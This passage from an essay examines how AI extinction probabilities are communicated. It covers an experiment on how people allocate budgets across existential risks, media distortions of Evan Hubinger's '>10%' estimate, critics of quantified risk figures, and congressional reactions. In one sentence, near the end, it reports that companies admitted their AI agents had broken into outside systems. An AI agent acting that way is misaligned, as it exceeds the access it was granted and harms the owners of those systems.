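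*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) tested whether people who want to act on a probability of disaster can use it sensibly. The 2,072 participants, members of the American public recruited online, played the director of an organisation with $100 million to divide among three unnamed existential risks. For each risk, they were told the chance of disaster and how far spending the whole budget on it would lower that chance. The aim was for humanity to survive all three.

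Since humanity has to survive every one of the risks, the overall chance of survival is the product of the separate chances:

*S* = (*s*₁ + *a*₁*v*₁) × (*s*₂ + *a*₂*v*₂) × (*s*₃ + *a*₃*v*₃)

Here *s* is the chance of surviving a risk if nobody spends anything on it, *v* is the share of the budget it gets, and *a* is how many points the whole budget would add to that chance. Suppose humanity faces two risks, with a 40% chance of surviving one and a 75% chance of surviving the other, and the whole budget would add 20 points to either. Spending everything on the more dangerous risk gives a 0.60 × 0.75 = 45% chance of surviving both. Splitting the money evenly gives 0.50 × 0.85 = 42.5%, and spending it all on the safer risk gives 0.40 × 0.95 = 38%. When money is equally effective against every risk, the most dangerous one should get the money first.

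Participants spread their money too evenly. They gave how much good the money would do about four-fifths of the weight that the best allocations required, but gave the chance of survival only about a quarter of the weight it needed. Describing the problem in terms of survival instead of disaster didn't help. Telling participants how many times the budget would multiply their chance of surviving each risk didn't help either, and mainly confused them. In that version, 59% failed a basic check of whether they were following the task, compared with about a third in the other versions.

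A p(doom) is one minus the chance of surviving AI, so it is the kind of information that people in these experiments underused. They were better at handling information about how much an effort would reduce the risk, which a p(doom) doesn't include. An appeal for money might therefore work better if it explained what the money would achieve than if it quoted a frightening percentage.

However, this mistake matters less for people with a moderate p(doom) than the experiments suggest. Raising humanity's chance of surviving AI by one percentage point improves its overall chance of survival by a tenth if the chance of surviving AI was 10%, but by only about a ninetieth if it was 90%. Raising the chance of surviving another risk from 99% to 100% improves the overall chance by about a hundredth. So someone whose p(doom) is 10% loses little by ignoring the baseline and asking only where money removes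 the most risk, but someone whose p(doom) is 90% could make a serious mistake by doing so.

Elga and colleagues didn't test motivation. Their participants had to spend a fixed budget of imaginary money, so none of them could show detachment by keeping it. The researchers want to repeat the work with policymakers, and suggest showing them complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk, so that nobody has to do the multiplication.

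### How "more than 10%" became "10% by 2030"

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but gave no probability. Within hours Evan Hubinger, who was staying at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger added that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

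Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) quotes a BBC passage noting that Hubinger considered the risk from current models "low" and hadn't explained how people would die. Headlines emphasized the number instead, including CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) and McGreevy's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) for Fox Business. The subheading of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* compares that chance with the New York Jets' slightly higher chance of reaching the playoffs.

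Journalists altered nearly every part of Hubinger's statement within two weeks:

- **The lower limit.** Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, left out "more than" in the headline, so that a figure compatible with 30% became exactly 10%.
- **The condition.** Maxwell's opening sentence says the 10% applies "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post, which the article goes on to quote, includes no such condition.
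- **The size.** Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, told Axios readers that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance", which would also describe Yann LeCun's estimate of under 0.01%.
- **The speaker and the deadline.** Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's name and Coxon's deadline.

The changed deadline is the most serious error. The Irish Times and one of the figure's sharpest critics used 2030 as well. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years from September 2026, only about a third of it falls before 2030. Moving all 10% into that period roughly triples the risk per year. People probably confused "the next decade" with "the end of the decade", and the percentage made the mistake easy to spread because "10% by 2030" is short enough for a headline.

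### A hunch with a percent sign

That critic, the data journalist Amanda Shendruk, calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) and says it has only its author's reputation behind it. The software engineer Gold agrees in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). Gold thinks most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume it is an expert estimate based on past cases, like an epidemiologist's. Geoffrey Hinton had said much the same to CNN in August, when he gave his usual 10% to 20% and said that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

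In the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts were far more accurate than the public on the questions that have resolved, so Shendruk overreaches when she says that studies show experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's. But those questions were about the near future, and she is right that nobody has shown that experts are better at forecasting extinction.

Gold would let AI researchers warn the public if they leave out "a made-up probability". Coxon's post did that, but it does not seem more responsible than a warning with a number. A reader might take "could kill us all by the end of the decade" to mean a 1% or an 80% chance. Hubinger, who replied with ">10%", at least told readers that one well-placed insider thought survival might be much more likely than not, although the figure strictly sets no upper limit.

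Shendruk also argues that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's current harms. She points to more than 1,600 cases in the AI Incident Database, including a self-driving car that struck a child and an 86-year-old woman who lost nearly $1 million to scammers using a deepfake. These cases show that the harms are real, but not that Hubinger's number drew attention away from them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the general claim in experiments with about 10,800 people, published in 2025. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Editors and legislators could still be distracted, because they have less time to divide among risks than survey respondents do.

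### Timothy Gowers and his grandson

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has described how a number can put pressure on someone. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was giving up his research to work on AI safety. He then set up an institute for mathematicians who wanted to help and asked Gowers, who won the medal in 1998, to join its advisory panel.

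Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure is correct only if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point off the total risk. If it meant a thousandth of a 10% risk, the answer would be about 800,000. Either way, the argument depends on how much mathematicians can change the risk, which is its weakest part because nobody knows whether they can change it by 0.1% or not at all.

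Gowers also admits that he had avoided reading about AI risk because he feared where it might lead. He asks whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. He compares this with what he did long ago when somebody told him that nobody could read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* and go on eating meat. He refused to read it, never did, and continued to eat meat.

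Gowers avoided the number because he feared it would oblige him to act, which is a different danger from detachment. He had no number when he did act. He joined the panel because he didn't know how worried to be and thought the stakes were high enough that more people should find out.

Tsimerman and Coxon gave up a great deal because of the danger, and Turner has left DeepMind, so alarm about AI doesn't stop everyone from acting. But people who hear a frightening figure and do nothing rarely make the news. People who publish an estimate don't always resign, either. A month after Hubinger's post, Irving (2026) put the risk at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, and readers could act on that estimate or ignore it.

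### What Congress was responding to

American politicians reacted within days. By 11 September, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Their proposals included a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, a special committee and a ban on superintelligence. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Congressman Greg Casar of Texas published their bill for a ban. It would also pause advanced AI until federal safety rules were in place (*‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, Fortune, 2026). The two men wanted a new Department of Artificial Intelligence as well (*AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, Roll Call, 2026).

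It is much harder to find anyone who was responding to the 10%. Solender quotes Hubinger's belief that AI could kill all humans but leaves out his figure, and none of the politicians in the article mentions it. A Reuters story, carried as Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), gives the figure, but none of the lawmakers it quotes mentions it either. Mark Kelly, a senator from Arizona, said that Washington needed "to wake up". This is weak evidence that the figure didn't move them, because quotations are short and a number can alarm someone who never repeats it.

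Coxon's resignation is more likely to have moved people to act. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that his post had more than 100 million views within days and led three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate to support the same legislation. Coxon had also given up his shares in the company, which made his fear more believable than a percentage could. But the two posts came so close together that even a daily record of politicians' actions could not separate their effects.

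Much of the activity had also begun earlier. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, had told Reuters in July that his AI bill would deal with "catastrophic risks". Six members of the House had proposed independent security audits the same month. California's governor signed a law on AI auditors on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, so work on it must have begun earlier. Politicians also had plenty of reasons to worry before Hubinger gave them a number. Since July, companies had been admitting that their AI agents had broken into outside systems, and more than 1,300 AI workers had signed a letter asking the government to help slow development down.

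Some who heard the warnings weren't persuaded. President Trump said he was worried about losing the AI race, not about extinction, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026). The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. The Democrat still supported the special committee on AI, because it would spare their own staff from having to learn about the subject.
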